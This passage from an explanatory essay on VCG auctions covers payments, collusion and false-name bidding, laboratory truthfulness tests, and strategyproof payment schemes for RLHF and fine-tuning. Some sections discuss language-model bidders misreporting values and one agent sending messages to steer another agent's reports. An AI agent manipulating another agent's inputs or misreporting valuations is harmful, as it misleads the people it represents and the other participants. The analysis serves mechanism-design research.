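In some networks, a planner can still pay less than under VCG by giving up the guarantee of buying the cheapest route. Karlin, Kempe and Tamir proposed one such mechanism in *Beyond VCG*. When there are two separate routes, it is equivalent to multiplying each route's total bid by the square root of its number of links and buying the route with the lower score. Chen, Elkind and colleagues (2009), in *Frugal Mechanism Design via Spectral Techniques*, give an example where one route is a single link that costs 1 and the other has $n$ links that cost nothing. With 100 free links and costs in pounds, the planner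 pays £1 per link under VCG, or £100 in total, and 10p per link under the square-root rule, or £10 in total. But if the 100 links cost 50p in total, the planner would buy the £1 link under the square-root rule, even though it costs more.

Chen and colleagues extend the idea to other team-hiring problems. They compare payments with the cheapest stable outcome of a pay-as-bid auction, and call the worst-case ratio the frugality ratio. For a single route, their mechanism's frugality ratio is at most twice the lowest that any truthful mechanism can achieve, leaving aside extremely irregular payment rules.

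VCG overpays less on average than in the worst case. Elkind and colleagues found that under several natural distributions of link costs, VCG pays about $\sqrt{n}$ times the true cost of a route with $n$ links. The cheapest truthful mechanism pays at most a logarithmic multiple of the true cost, but the planner must know the distributions to design it.

These results are of little use for estimating what the grid operator would pay. Every link on a route is essential, so each link's owner can collect the whole difference in cost between the two routes. But households can replace one another, and each additional household makes the others easier to replace.

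### Who covers the bill?

Suppose the operator had no money, and the households had to pay one another. Return to the job of cutting 3 kWh between two households, and let $J(b_1, b_2)$ be the lowest total cost by their reports. An efficient, truthful mechanism must use Groves payments, which add up to

$$h_1(b_2) + h_2(b_1) - J(b_1, b_2).$$

For the budget to balance, this must be zero for every pair of reports. $J$ is 45p if both households have a rate of 10p, 90p if both have a rate of 20p, and 60p if they have one of each. The two cases with equal rates use the same four values of $h_1$ and $h_2$ as the two cases with different rates, so balance would require 45p + 90p to equal 60p + 60p, but the first sum is 135p and the second is 120p. For the same reason, the operator could not promise to spend the same fixed sum, such as £1, for every pair of reports.

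Although payments can balance in special cases, Green and Laffont proved that truthfulness, efficiency and a balanced budget are incompatible in general. For example, suppose a factory would pay £50 for extra electricity that a household could free up at a cost of £20. VCG charges the factory £20 and pays the household £50, so somebody else must cover the £30 difference. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that the problem remains even if honesty only has to be best on average while the other side is honest. If it is uncertain whether a trade is worthwhile, and both sides are free to walk away, no mechanism can arrange all the worthwhile trades without outside money.

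Rothkopf (2007), in *Thirteen Reasons Why the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Process Is Not Practical*, adds that a tax or surcharge to fill the gap has its own economic costs, which the usual claim that VCG is efficient leaves out. A slightly less efficient allocation might be better overall if it needed a smaller subsidy.

When agents pay the planner, the problem is surplus money, much of which the planner can return. In *Optimal Decision-Making With Minimal Waste*, Cavallo proposes giving each of $n$ agents $1/n$ of the lowest revenue that VCG could raise given the others' reports. An agent can't change its own refund by changing its report, so honesty remains its best choice. Suppose three neighbours value a parking space at £100, £90 and £80. The winner pays £90. The first two neighbours are each refunded £26.67 and the third £30, so only £6.67 leaves the group.

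The grid operator has no surplus to hand back, but if it knew that no rate exceeds 0.5, it could deduct £3.14 each from B's and C's payments, as well as the £6.67 from A's. The bill would then fall to £40.39.

### Lying together

Truthfulness protects the planner against one liar at a time. B and C can do better by lying together, as the table shows.

| | All honest | Only B claims 0.4 | B and C both claim 0.4 |
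|---|---|---|---|
| B's utility | £6.67 | £5.44 | £7.56 |
| C's utility | £6.67 | £9.14 | £7.56 |
| A's utility | £20.00 | £30.48 | £53.33 |
| True social cost | £20.00 | £21.22 | £22.22 |
| Operator's bill | £53.33 | £66.29 | £90.67 |

B's exaggeration costs B money but makes C look harder to replace, and C's exaggeration makes B look harder to replace. Together they gain £1.78, while the operator pays an extra £37.33. Most of that goes to A, who has told the truth throughout and could easily afford to compensate B and C for exaggerating.

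If A joins in, there is no limit to what the operator could pay. If all three claimed ten times their true rates, the allocation would stay the same and the operator would pay £533.33. Bachrach, Key and Zadimoghaddam (2010), in *Collusion in VCG Path Procurement Auctions*, show that colluders on a network can raise payments without limit whenever every route uses at least one of them. In their example, one colluder owns a link on the cheapest route and another owns a link on the only alternative. If the second colluder claims a cost of 100, the planner pays the first colluder 100 instead of 2, and the two can split the money.

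Colluders on the same route earn more by understating their costs. Bachrach and colleagues describe a route of three links, which cost 1 each, competing with a route that costs 4. The three links' owners receive 2 each when they report truthfully, but if they all report a cost of zero, they receive 4 each and their combined profit rises from 3 to 9.

When work is divisible, an agent can profit by breaking an agreement to collude. If B and C have such an agreement and C keeps its promise while B secretly answers honestly, B earns £9.14 instead of £7.56, because honesty is a dominant strategy. Rothkopf's warning that collusion in Vickrey auctions is stable concerns the sale of one item. If a bidder who values the item at $100 pays a rival who values it at $90 to stay out, the rival gains nothing by breaking the deal, because the first bidder still bids $100 and wins.

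Colluders also have to agree on how to share the gains. Bachrach and colleagues give an example in which two owners on the cheapest route could gain a utility of 12 by themselves, and two on another route could gain 4, but all four together could still gain only 12, so no division would satisfy both pairs. But Bachrach (2010) proved in *Honor Among Thieves* that colluders who buy identical units in a VCG auction can always share the gains stably. Kilowatt-hours are more like those units than like links in a route, so the operator shouldn't rely on disagreements between households to prevent collusion.

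The power station would be a better safeguard. With its offer of £2.25 available, B and C would each earn £6.02 if everyone were honest, but £4.75 if both claimed 0.4. They could still gain about 8p each by exaggerating less.

Households can also get much of the benefit of collusion legally, by merging. If B and C sign up through one company that reports their combined costs honestly, the company earns £20, compared with £13.33 for the two households separately, and the operator's bill rises to £60. This matters for the British service, where companies bid on behalf of many households.

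### One agent under several names

Splitting up can be as profitable as merging. Suppose one route costs its owner £120 and a competing route costs £110. If the first owner reports honestly, the planner chooses the other route. But if that owner registers the two halves of the route under different names and claims that each costs nothing, the planner pays £110 for each half, and the owner makes a profit of £100.

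Sakurai, Yokoo and Matsubara pointed out in 1999 that a bidder can gain by bidding under several names. In Rothkopf's version of the problem, one bidder is willing to pay up to $2 for three items together, and another up to $3. Under one name, the second bidder would win and pay $2. If it enters under three names, each bidding $1 for a different item, it gets all three and pays nothing.

Household B would not gain by registering as two households. If each had a rate of 0.4, the two accounts would describe its costs correctly, but its utility would fall from £6.67 to £5.71 because each account would make the other easier to replace. Invented households are a greater risk when the planner pays a fixed fee for every answer, though a grid operator can guard against them by asking each household to show that it has a meter.

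### Which objections apply to the grid?

Ausubel and Milgrom trace several of VCG's failures to the same cause. In their main example, one bidder will pay $2 billion for two radio licences together but nothing for one, while two others will each pay $2 billion for a single licence. VCG gives each of those two a licence and charges them nothing. If either of them withdrew, revenue would rise to $2 billion.

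The result is outside the core, meaning that some group including the seller could make a deal that all its members prefer. Here, the seller and the first bidder could trade at any price up to $2 billion. Ausubel and Milgrom prove that this cannot happen if the goods are substitutes for every bidder, that is, if a rise in the price of one good never reduces demand for another. Under this condition, losing bidders cannot profit by colluding, and no bidder can profit by bidding under several names.

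The three households behave much like substitutes, since A saves the operator £53.33 if only B is available, but £20 if C is available too. The VCG outcome is in the core, because the operator couldn't get the job done for less by dropping any household while keeping the others as well off. But winners can still collude when agents are substitutes, as B and C do.

Bidders might still be reluctant to reveal their costs. Rothkopf imagines a builder who wins a contract with an honest bid of $100 million when the next bid is $150 million. Banks, unions and licensing boards would then know that the builder has $50 million to spare. Large gaps between bids and payments can also embarrass a government. In a New Zealand sale of radio spectrum, one company bid NZ$100,000 and paid NZ$6.

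The planner can cheat too. Rothkopf notes that a seller could invent a bid just below the winner's to raise the price. A grid operator that learns costs from comparisons could cheat without inventing a bidder, by quietly reducing its cost estimates for B and C when it calculates A's payment. Reducing them by a tenth would save it £3, and A would have no way to tell.

### What learning adds

Learning makes the total bill harder to predict. Each VCG payment is the sum of one estimated cost difference for every other agent, so the $N$ payments together can contain $N(N-1)$ learning errors, or 6 for three households and 9,900 for a hundred. Independent errors would largely cancel out, but if every household overestimates how bad the cold is, the errors all raise the bill.

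Repetition also helps colluders keep to their agreements, as with A and B earlier. In a single round, B gains £1.59 by breaking its deal with C. But if C then returns to honest answers, B loses 89p on every later evening, so after two of those evenings it has lost more than it gained. If the planner pools old and new answers, the estimates change only gradually, which makes betrayal less profitable and harder to spot.

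Even without collusion, a series of truthful auctions need not be truthful as a whole. Rothkopf gives Adam Juda's example of a builder who needs one ton of sand by Wednesday and can bid in Vickrey auctions on Monday and Tuesday. The builder's best bid on Monday depends on the competition on Tuesday. A household that will tolerate only one cold evening a week has the same problem.

### Core-selecting and ascending auctions

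Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that VCG payments don't balance and can be expensive, and they suggest combining preference learning with core-selecting or ascending auctions in future work.

A core-selecting auction sets payments so that no group could do better by making its own deal. In the example with 100 links, the planner would pay no more than £110 for the route, since the other route would accept that amount. It might pay each link its bid plus an equal share of the gap between the total of the bids and £110. If all the links are honest, the gap is £10 and each link receives £1.10. But a link that claimed £5 would receive £5.06, so honesty is no longer its best choice. For the three households, the VCG outcome is already in the core, so a core-selecting auction that gave them as much as the core allows would change nothing.

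In an ascending auction, bidders respond to prices over several rounds. *Ascending Auctions with Package Bidding* (Ausubel and Milgrom, 2001) describes an auction in which buyers can bid on any combination of goods. If all buyers bid straightforwardly, the outcome is in the core. When the goods are substitutes, straightforward bidding is an ex post Nash equilibrium.

A buyer of electricity cuts would run such an auction in reverse, lowering its prices until the households offered just enough. This suits people who can't state their costs, since in each round they only have to say which cut they would choose at the current prices. But as with other adaptive questions, honesty would be best only if the others were honest too. Marshall and Marx find in *The Vulnerability of Auctions to Bidder Collusion* that the rules for registering bidders and for revealing information during an auction can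 block some kinds of collusion or accidentally make them easier.

### Where VCG is used

In 2007, Rothkopf knew of no commercial use of VCG beyond simple second-price auctions and sales of identical items at a single price. Ausubel and Milgrom doubted that VCG was rare mainly because of its complexity, since buyers had run other complicated auctions for school milk in Chile and bus routes in London.

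Online advertising has since become a large exception. By 2014, Facebook was selling advertisements through a VCG auction, while Google and Microsoft sold search advertisements through a generalised second-price auction. In a generalised second-price auction, each advertiser pays roughly the next bid below its own, and bidding truthfully is not always the best strategy.

Advertising avoids several difficulties that a grid operator would face. The platform receives the payments, so it needs no subsidy. Many advertisers compete for each space, and they can state what an advertisement is worth to them as a number. In Britain, where companies bid to supply cuts in household electricity use, NESO still pays them the prices they ask.

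## Do people and AI agents report honestly under these rules?

A proof of truthfulness shows that an agent earns the most by reporting truthfully. Agents may still misreport, and many people do in laboratory experiments.

### Laboratory tests

Most of these experiments use the pivotal mechanism, which is VCG applied to a yes-or-no decision about a shared project. Suppose two neighbours could build a bike shed for £20, splitting the cost equally. The shed is worth £9 to the first and £13 to the second. They build it if their reported values add up to at least £20. Anyone whose report changes the decision pays a tax equal to the other's loss. If both are honest, they build the shed and the first neighbour loses £1, so the second pays a tax of £1.

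In *Experiments with the Pivot Process for Providing Public Goods*, Attiyeh, Franciosi and Isaac (2000) explained rules like these to people who each knew only their own value. About 10% of the reports were truthful, and 13 of the 20 subjects never reported their true value, according to Healy (2005), in *Learning Dynamics for Mechanism Design*. Attiyeh and colleagues could not explain why so few reports were truthful.

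Mori and Kawagoe (2001) suggested that people misreport because, in any particular situation, some lies do just as well as the truth. If the first neighbour reports £9, the second gets the same result from any report of £11 or more. To see why the truth, £13, is still the safest choice, the second neighbour has to think through everything the first might report. Mori and Kawagoe found that people were truthful much more often when they had detailed tables of what each combination of reports would pay.

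In *Secure Implementation Experiments*, Cason, Saijo and colleagues compared the pivotal mechanism with another truthful mechanism, in which pairs of people chose the size of a project and one number described each person's preferences. Truthful reports were more common in the second mechanism, where every lie changes the size of the project and costs the liar money.

In *The Pivotal Mechanism Versus the Voluntary Contribution Mechanism*, Homma, Shen and colleagues (2018) used the same values as the bike shed example. They told 40 students both values, gave them payoff tables without explaining any rules, and had them play 20 rounds in changing pairs. Students chose whole numbers. In both roles, reporting one below the true value always earned as much as reporting the true value, and many students chose the lower number instead.

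| Experiment | What subjects had to work with | Truthful reports |
|---|---|---|
| Attiyeh and colleagues | Rules, groups of five or ten | About 10% |
| Mori and Kawagoe | Rules only | 16% |
| Mori and Kawagoe | Rules and payoff tables | 47% |
| Cason and colleagues, pivotal mechanism | Pairs | Both people chose a dominant strategy in half of pairs |
| Cason and colleagues, choice of project size | Pairs | 81% |
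| Healy, choice of project size | Groups of five, 50 rounds, a payoff calculator | 50% |
| Homma and colleagues | Payoff tables only, pairs who knew both values | 18% and 40% for the two roles, or 74% and 82% if reports one below the true value count too |

The rows differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, except for the two pairs that come from the same experimenters. Those pairs suggest that people are more honest when they can see the payoffs and when lying costs them something.

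People can also reach a good result without honest reporting. Homma and colleagues had another 40 students offer contributions to a project, which went ahead if the offers covered its cost. This scheme isn't truthful, but 78% of pairs reached its best equilibrium, and they earned more because nobody paid a tax. However, the students knew each other's values, which households usually don't.

### Lies that cost the liar nothing

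When one number describes household A's costs, A is in the more favourable of the two situations that Cason and colleagues compared, because any false rate changes its cut and loses it money. If the planner adds the cube of the cut as a second feature, A can lie without losing money. It could claim a cost of $0.05a^2 + a^3/300$ pounds instead of its true cost of $0.1a^2$, and it would still cut 10 kWh and receive £30. But larger cuts by A would look more expensive, so the operator would have to pay B and C £12.22 each instead of £11.67.

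Healy's experiment had the same feature, since two numbers described each person's preferences and one number described the outcome. Half of the reports were untruthful, and most of those were close to a lie that did not lower the person's payoff. VCG was still the most efficient of the five mechanisms Healy tested.

Lies that don't reduce the liar's profit can also lead to a bad outcome in which nobody gains by changing their own bid, as Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato (2007) point out. Suppose the three plumbers, whose costs are £100, £130 and £150, bid £160, £50 and £150. The second plumber gets the job and is paid £150, a profit of £20. The first could win only by bidding below £50 and losing money, so bidding £160 is at least as good as any other bid. The job doesn't go to the plumber with the lowest cost, although each bid is a best response to the others.

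Healy found that people's reports depended on what the others had done over roughly the last five rounds. The guarantee for the multi-round version of learning from comparisons may therefore not hold for people, because it assumes that an agent's neighbours don't react to past allocations.

### Obviously strategy-proof mechanisms

People make fewer mistakes in an auction where the price rises until one bidder is left than in a sealed-bid second-price auction, although the two are nearly the same game. *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2017) offers an explanation based on obviously dominant strategies. A strategy is obviously dominant if, compared with any other strategy, its worst possible result from the point where the two first differ is at least as good as the other's best possible result. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if honesty is an obviously dominant strategy for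 every agent.

A sealed-bid auction that hires the cheapest plumber fails this test. An honest bid of £100 might lose and earn nothing, while a bid of £110 might win and earn £30. The plumber can see that honesty is better only by comparing the two bids against the same rivals. Whenever a bid of £110 would win, a bid of £100 would also win, at the same price.

Now suppose the customer starts at £200 and lowers the price until one plumber remains. A plumber whose costs are £100 can safely stay in while the price is above that, since they can leave at £100 without losing anything. Below £100, staying in can't gain them anything and could lead to a loss, so they never have to think about their rivals' bids when deciding whether to leave.

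VCG payments for divisible work have the same difficulty as the sealed bid. If household A reports honestly and its neighbours turn out to have almost no costs, it earns almost nothing. If A claims a rate of 0.2 and its neighbours have rates of 0.4, it earns £50. An honest report would have earned £53.33 against those same neighbours, but A will notice this only if it compares the two reports while keeping the neighbours' rates the same.

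Li proves that a strategy is obviously dominant exactly when someone could recognise it as dominant without case-by-case reasoning. Li also ran an experiment comparing three pairs of mechanisms. In each pair, people chose the dominant strategy significantly more often in the obviously strategy-proof version, even after five rounds with feedback.

Later evidence is less favourable. In *Testing the simplicity of strategy-proof mechanisms* (Brown, Stephenson and Velez, 2024), 160 people divided 20 units in pairs. Each person had an ideal amount and lost money for every unit above or below it. When people were asked for their ideal amounts, about half of the pairs reached the intended division. An obviously strategy-proof version, which moved towards the division one unit at a time, did no better. People chose correctly more often at each step, but they had to get several steps right in a row.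 The sessions for this version took place in 2021 and the others in 2017, so differences between the groups of students may have affected the results.

A third version helped far more: people could see their partner's tentative report and the payoff from each report they could make themselves, and could revise their own until time ran out. In auctions, too, much of the advantage of a moving price seems to come from what bidders see. Bidders' sealed bids come much closer to their true values after they have watched a price clock play out the results of earlier rounds.

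### When agents cannot inspect the estimates

A planner that learns costs from comparisons can't easily give households the kind of help that worked in these experiments. A payoff table needs a row for each possible report, and a household could answer 1,000 comparisons in more than $10^{300}$ ways. The planner could show household A what it would earn at each estimated rate, but A wouldn't know how its answers affect the estimate.

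A could also wrongly conclude from experience that exaggerating pays. It earns an average of £3 per kilowatt-hour when it answers honestly and £3.33 when it answers as though its rate were 0.2. If A judges by this average, exaggerating looks better, even though it then sells fewer units and ends up worse off.

On the other hand, a household that can't follow the calculation will also struggle to find the rare profitable lie. "Which would you rather do?" is easier to answer honestly than "What is your price?", and a household may not think of it as a bid. The experiments on stated values don't settle which of these effects is stronger.

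Live feedback might help, but if B and C could see each other's tentative answers, they could coordinate the joint exaggeration that earns them £1.78. Showing each household only its own provisional cut and payment would be safer.

VCG requires agents to trust the operator. Li also proves that if a planner can make each agent only promises whose breach that agent could detect, the rules it can run are exactly the obviously strategy-proof ones. VCG is not one of them, because A could not detect an operator quietly lowering its estimates for B and C.

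A falling price would avoid both problems if the job were simple enough. Suppose each household could cut either 10 kWh or nothing, and the operator needed two of the three to take part. The operator would start at £50 and keep asking who was still willing as it lowered the price. At £20, B and C would both be ready to leave, so the operator would let one go and pay the other two households £20 each. Households would only have to compare a paid cut with no cut, and the operator would pay £40 instead of £53.33. But the cuts would cost the households £30 instead of £20, because the operator could no longer divide the work efficiently.

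Landolt and colleagues tested their preference-based mechanism only in simulations. A laboratory test would be hard to design. Experimenters normally assign each subject a cost in money, so that they know what a truthful report would be. But a subject who knows that one option costs 10p and the other 90p will pick the cheaper one every time, and this consistency would lead the planner to misjudge the costs. If subjects bore real discomfort instead, their answers would probably be noisier, but nobody would know what a truthful report would be.

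### Language-model bidders

Software could bid on a household's behalf and might not share people's difficulties. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, tested two language models from Meta in a sealed-bid VCG auction for a single item, with three bidders and 30 trials per model. The bidder with the highest value, 90, won every trial. In this role, Llama 4 Scout bid exactly 90 in all 30 trials, while the smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so only once, with bids ranging from 75 to 100.

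This difference is less worrying than it looks because the design gives the other two bidders values of 40 and 65. If they bid honestly, any bid above 65 wins the item at a price of 65, so the smaller model's inaccuracy did not reduce its payoff. Many of the people in Healy's experiment also misreported when doing so did not reduce their payoff. An operator that checked only who won would have noticed no difference between the models, but if a rival had bid 88, a bid of 75 would have lost the item.

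Llama 4 Scout's perfect record of honesty may not be due to VCG. The model may have learned from its training text to bid its value in this kind of auction, or it may repeat the value in its prompt. Running the same test with a pay-as-bid auction would help show why it bids honestly. If it still bid 90 there, it would be honest regardless of the payment rule. This would be convenient for the planner, but whoever the model represents would pay more than necessary.

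Small technical choices matter in such tests. In a first run, Llama 4 Scout appeared less truthful because the experimenters' software read the first number in its answer as the bid, although the bid was the last number. Both models were well behind the strongest models available in 2026, so the results are weak evidence of how stronger models would behave.

Albayaydh and Zhao also tried a task closer to the grid operator's, in which three agents with private costs had six rounds to agree on how to divide five jobs. The agents succeeded in only 1 of 24 trials. The task had no VCG payments and no planner to choose the allocation. The failures may reflect trouble with coordination more than dishonesty, since all three agents had to accept the same assignment.

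### Agents whose preferences depend on the prompt

*The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis (Guo, 2026), raises the more basic objection that standard truthful auctions, including VCG, fail for language-model agents whose valuations depend on their prompts. Guo proposes obviously strategy-proof mechanisms instead. Guo also estimates a "violation parameter" for four models from 2,500 game instances, and warns that the values will change as developers update the models.

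Whether this undermines the VCG theorem depends on what the prompt changes. Suppose a household tells its bidding agent that someone is ill at home, and the agent raises its estimate of the household's rate from 0.1 to 0.2. The new rate is a different cost, and the theorem still applies if that cost stays fixed while the planner collects bids.

Now suppose nothing has changed at home, but the agent gives a rate of 0.1 when asked what a cold evening would cost and 0.2 when asked how much compensation it would want. If the true rate is 0.1, reporting 0.2 loses £2.22. If the true rate is 0.2, reporting 0.1 loses £3.33. The agent can't avoid both losses, because nothing determines which rate is true. The theorem compares an honest report with other reports, so it doesn't apply to an agent that has no honest report to make. This is a reason not to rely on VCG for such an agent, but it isn't a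 counterexample to the theorem. People whose answers depend on the wording of a question pose the same problem.

But the agent usually acts for somebody. If household A's own rate is 0.1, A bears the cost of the evening, and the agent's unstable answers are errors in reporting A's preferences. The theorem still holds for A, which does best if its agent reports 0.1 however the question is worded. VCG payments therefore give A a reason to want a reliable agent, but they can't make the agent reliable.

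The objection is strongest when other participants can influence the prompt. If B's agent can send messages to A's agent, it might persuade A's agent that cold evenings are harmless, and A would then cut too much. B would have changed what A's agent reports without making a false report of its own, and the VCG proof doesn't cover this interference. Sealed bids would prevent it if the planner also kept the agents from exchanging messages beforehand.

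Mechanisms that are obviously strategy-proof would help an agent that knows what it wants but reasons badly about its rivals, because it would find a falling price easier to handle than a sealed bid. But Li's definition also takes each agent's preferences as given. An agent that values an evening at £10 when the question is worded one way and £20 when it is worded another would still not know when to leave the auction.

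## Can such payments secure honest feedback for training AI models?

Language models are also trained on people's comparisons, and those people may care about the result. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer fits scores to labellers' comparisons of responses, then trains the language model to give high-scoring responses more often, usually with a penalty for drifting far from its starting version. The developer is the planner and the trained model is the allocation, but everyone gets the same model, whereas the households could get different allocations.

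People with different tastes therefore compete over a single model. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two labellers and two features, which we can call humour and caution. One response scores ½ on both features, and another scores ¾ on humour and zero on caution. Labeller 1 cares only about humour and labeller 2 only about caution, each with a weight of 1. If both are honest, a developer who maximises total utility picks the balanced response, which is worth ½ to each of them. If labeller 1 answers as though caution had a weight of −1, the developer picks the funnier response, which is worth ¾ to labeller 1 and nothing to labeller 2.

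The lie would be hard to spot, because under the Bradley–Terry model labeller 1 picks the funnier response over the balanced one 56% of the time when honest and 68% when lying.

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a developer who maximises the utility of the worst-off labeller can be misled by the same lie, because a labeller can pretend to be the one who would suffer most.

### How much damage can one labeller do?

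With more labellers, one liar can ruin the result for everyone else. In a version of Kleine Buening and colleagues' construction with eleven labellers, ten of them value helpfulness with a weight of 1. The eleventh doesn't care about helpfulness and prefers an unhelpful response by 0.01. This response is full of exclamation marks, which none of the labellers care about. The developer allows weights of up to 10, so the eleventh labeller answers as though exclamation marks had a weight of 10, which is just enough to outweigh the other ten labellers. The developer then trains a model with a total value of 0.01, when about 10 was possible.

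The liar can do this only because the other ten have mild preferences compared with the limit. If each of them also had a weight of 10, one person could not outvote them. A tighter limit would also protect the ten, but it would prevent people with strong preferences from expressing them.

### What honesty costs without payments

The developer could instead look for a training method under which honesty is always each labeller's best choice. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ labellers whose utilities lie between 0 and 1, the average utility under any such method can fall short of the best possible by $(k-1)/k$. With ten labellers, that is 90% of the available welfare.

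The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a result about elections that Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite published separately in the 1970s. If a voting rule always picks one winner and at least three candidates can win, then either some voter can sometimes gain by lying, or the rule is a dictatorship in which one particular voter always gets their favourite.

To apply the theorem, Kleine Buening and colleagues turn each election into a training problem. Each candidate becomes a response with its own feature, so labellers can rank the responses in any order. A labeller's favourite is worth 1 to them, their second choice almost 1, and everything else almost nothing. A strategyproof training method then acts as a strategyproof voting rule, so the theorem leaves two possibilities.

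If the method is a dictatorship with labeller 1 in charge, it can pick a response that is much worse for the group. When labeller 1 likes response X best and Y second, while everyone else likes Y best and X least, the method picks X, with a total value of 1, although Y has a total value of nearly $k$. If the method isn't a dictatorship, it can only pick from two responses, and sometimes all the labellers find both nearly worthless.

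Choosing at random doesn't improve the worst case. Gibbard later proved that a strategyproof random rule must be a lottery over dictatorships and rules that pick from a fixed pair. Suppose each labeller has a different favourite, but they all share a second choice. The dictatorships never pick it, and the fixed pairs rarely include it if many responses could have been the shared second choice. The total value therefore stays close to 1 when it could have been nearly $k$.

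This loss is separate from the distortion from pooling honest answers, because it remains even if the developer learns every labeller's reported preferences perfectly. It is a worst-case loss, and a dictatorship would do little harm among people who mostly agree. The theorem also assumes that there are no payments. A voter can then claim an intense preference for free, whereas under VCG a labeller whose claim changes the model must pay for the others' loss.

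### Taking the median

Kleine Buening and colleagues also show how to avoid most of the loss without payments, under the strong assumption that the developer can set each of the model's features independently. If humour and caution each range from −1 to 1, for example, every combination must be possible, even extreme humour with extreme caution. The best model for any set of weights then has each feature at one end of its range, so only the sign of each weight matters.

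The developer estimates each labeller's weights separately and takes the median weight for each feature. A labeller who likes humour can't gain by exaggerating. If the median weight on humour is positive, the model is already as funny as it can be, and if it is negative, raising the labeller's claimed weight from 1 to 1,000 doesn't change it.

With an odd number of labellers, this amounts to a majority vote on each feature, so strength of feeling doesn't count. If three labellers have humour weights of 0.1, 0.1 and −1, the developer chooses maximum humour, with a total value of −0.8, even though minimum humour would give +0.8.

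The developer has only estimates of the weights, and an honest labeller who slightly likes humour may appear to dislike it. The method therefore considers all the weights that are consistent with each labeller's answers, works out every median they could produce, and chooses the model with the best worst case. Suppose each labeller answers $n$ comparisons and there are $d$ features. Leaving out constants and logarithms, labeller $i$ can gain at most

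$$\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

by lying, with high probability. The factor $\kappa_i$ is small if labeller $i$'s comparisons are informative about every model that the developer might train. Ordinary RLHF guarantees need good data only about the best model, but a liar could push the developer towards any of them.

If the labellers are honest, the bound on the loss in average utility is of order

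$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + \kappa^* k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

where $\kappa^*$ depends on how well the comparisons cover the best model. When the number of labellers doubles, each of them has to answer four times as many comparisons to stop the second term from growing, which makes eight times as many in total.

The first term seems to need an extra assumption. According to the proof, the median and the average of the labellers' weights approach each other as the number of labellers grows, which is true if opinions are symmetric around their average. But if we add more labellers to the humour example in the same proportions, the median stays at 0.1 and the average at −0.27, so the developer keeps choosing the wrong model however many people it asks.

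### Charging labellers for their influence

With payments, training can again take into account how strongly labellers feel. In an early proposal, *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024), labellers report probabilities instead of a single choice. A labeller who slightly prefers the first of two answers might report 60% for the first and 40% for the second.

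Their example of manipulation uses a rule that takes the lowest probability anyone gives to each answer and rescales these figures to add up to 100%. One labeller's true opinion is 60–40, and all the others report 20–80. The lowest figures are 20% and 40%, so the honest result is 33–67. If the first labeller reports 87–13 instead, the lowest figures become 20% and 13%, and the result is the 60–40 that labeller wanted.

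Park and colleagues treat the distance $d$ between a labeller's opinion and the combined opinion as that labeller's cost. The developer chooses the combined opinion $p^*$ that minimises the total distance, and charges labeller $i$

$$\sum_{j\neq i} d(P_j, p^*) - \min_p \sum_{j\neq i} d(P_j, p),$$

where $P_j$ is the opinion that labeller $j$ reports. This is the amount by which labeller $i$ moves the result away from the others, so the usual VCG proof shows that honesty is best.

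The proof requires the labeller's disappointment, measured in money, to equal the distance the developer has chosen. If a labeller cares twice as much as the formula assumes, the charge is too small to deter exaggeration. Park and colleagues' experiments test how well they can model different people's preferences, but they don't test the payments.

### Charging clients

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, apply VCG to customers instead of labellers. Their examples are departments of one company, or hospitals in one city, that share the cost of a fine-tuned model but want slightly different things from it. Client $i$ reports its number of members $w_i$ and a score for every possible response. Let $v_i(\theta)$ be the average score that client $i$ gives to the responses of model $\theta$, and $D(\theta)$ the penalty for moving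 away from the initial model. The developer trains the model $\theta^*$ that maximises

$$\sum_i w_i v_i(\theta) - D(\theta).$$

Client $i$ then pays

$$p_i = \max_\theta\Big[\sum_{j\neq i} w_j v_j(\theta) - D(\theta)\Big] - \Big[\sum_{j\neq i} w_j v_j(\theta^*) - D(\theta^*)\Big].$$

Apart from the penalty, this is the standard VCG formula for people who receive something of value. The penalty has the same effect as adding a participant who always reports honestly and wants the model to stay as it is. Sun and colleagues prove that honest clients never lose by taking part and that the developer never has to pay a client. As in Holmström's theorem, under standard penalties any other truthful payment rule can differ from this one only by an amount that doesn't depend on the client's own report.

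Without payments, clients nearly always have a reason to lie. Sun and colleagues prove that if a client's scores for the responses are all positive but not all equal, it can gain by understating the score of its least favourite response, whatever other clients report.

For example, a company's legal and marketing departments might share a model that answers in a careful style half the time and a casual style the other half. The legal department values a fully careful model at £1,000 and a fully casual one at £500. The marketing department values the careful model at nothing and the casual one at £1,000. The penalty is £1,000 times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. The table shows what happens if the legal department claims that the casual style is worthless to it.

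| | Legal is honest | Legal lies |
|---|---|---|
| Share of careful answers | 38% | 50% |
| Value to legal | £689 | £750 |
| VCG charge to legal | £28 | £120 |
| Legal's utility | £661 | £630 |

The lie would gain the legal department £61 if the model were free, but it loses £31 under VCG.

Sun and colleagues also allow for errors in the scores. If the scores the developer uses are never wrong by more than $\epsilon$ for any response, client $i$ can gain at most $2w_i\epsilon$ by lying. The reasoning is the same as for households with estimated costs. The factor of 2 appears because the errors for two models can go in opposite directions. The error limit must hold for every response the model could give. This is demanding because a score fitted to people's comparisons may be badly wrong for responses unlike the ones they compared.

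### What the experiments add

Sun and colleagues tested the payments with versions of Meta's Llama 2 that they had fine-tuned for different goals. They also ran simulations based on published results for other fine-tuned models. In one simulation, a group of four wanted helpfulness, a group of five wanted harmlessness and a group of three wanted humour. The group of four exaggerated or understated its size, while the other two reported theirs honestly. The charges in the table are the difference between the reported value and utility.

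| Size the group claimed | Value of the model to the group | Charge | Utility | Total value to all groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 6.51 |
| 4 (true) | 1.05 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 6.94 |
| 6 | 1.05 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 6.94 |
| 8 | 3.54 | 5.37 | −1.83 | 4.68 |
| 12 | 4.00 | 6.51 | −2.51 | 4.00 |

The group gets exactly the model it wants by claiming 12 members. The other two groups get nothing, and the charge equals their total loss.

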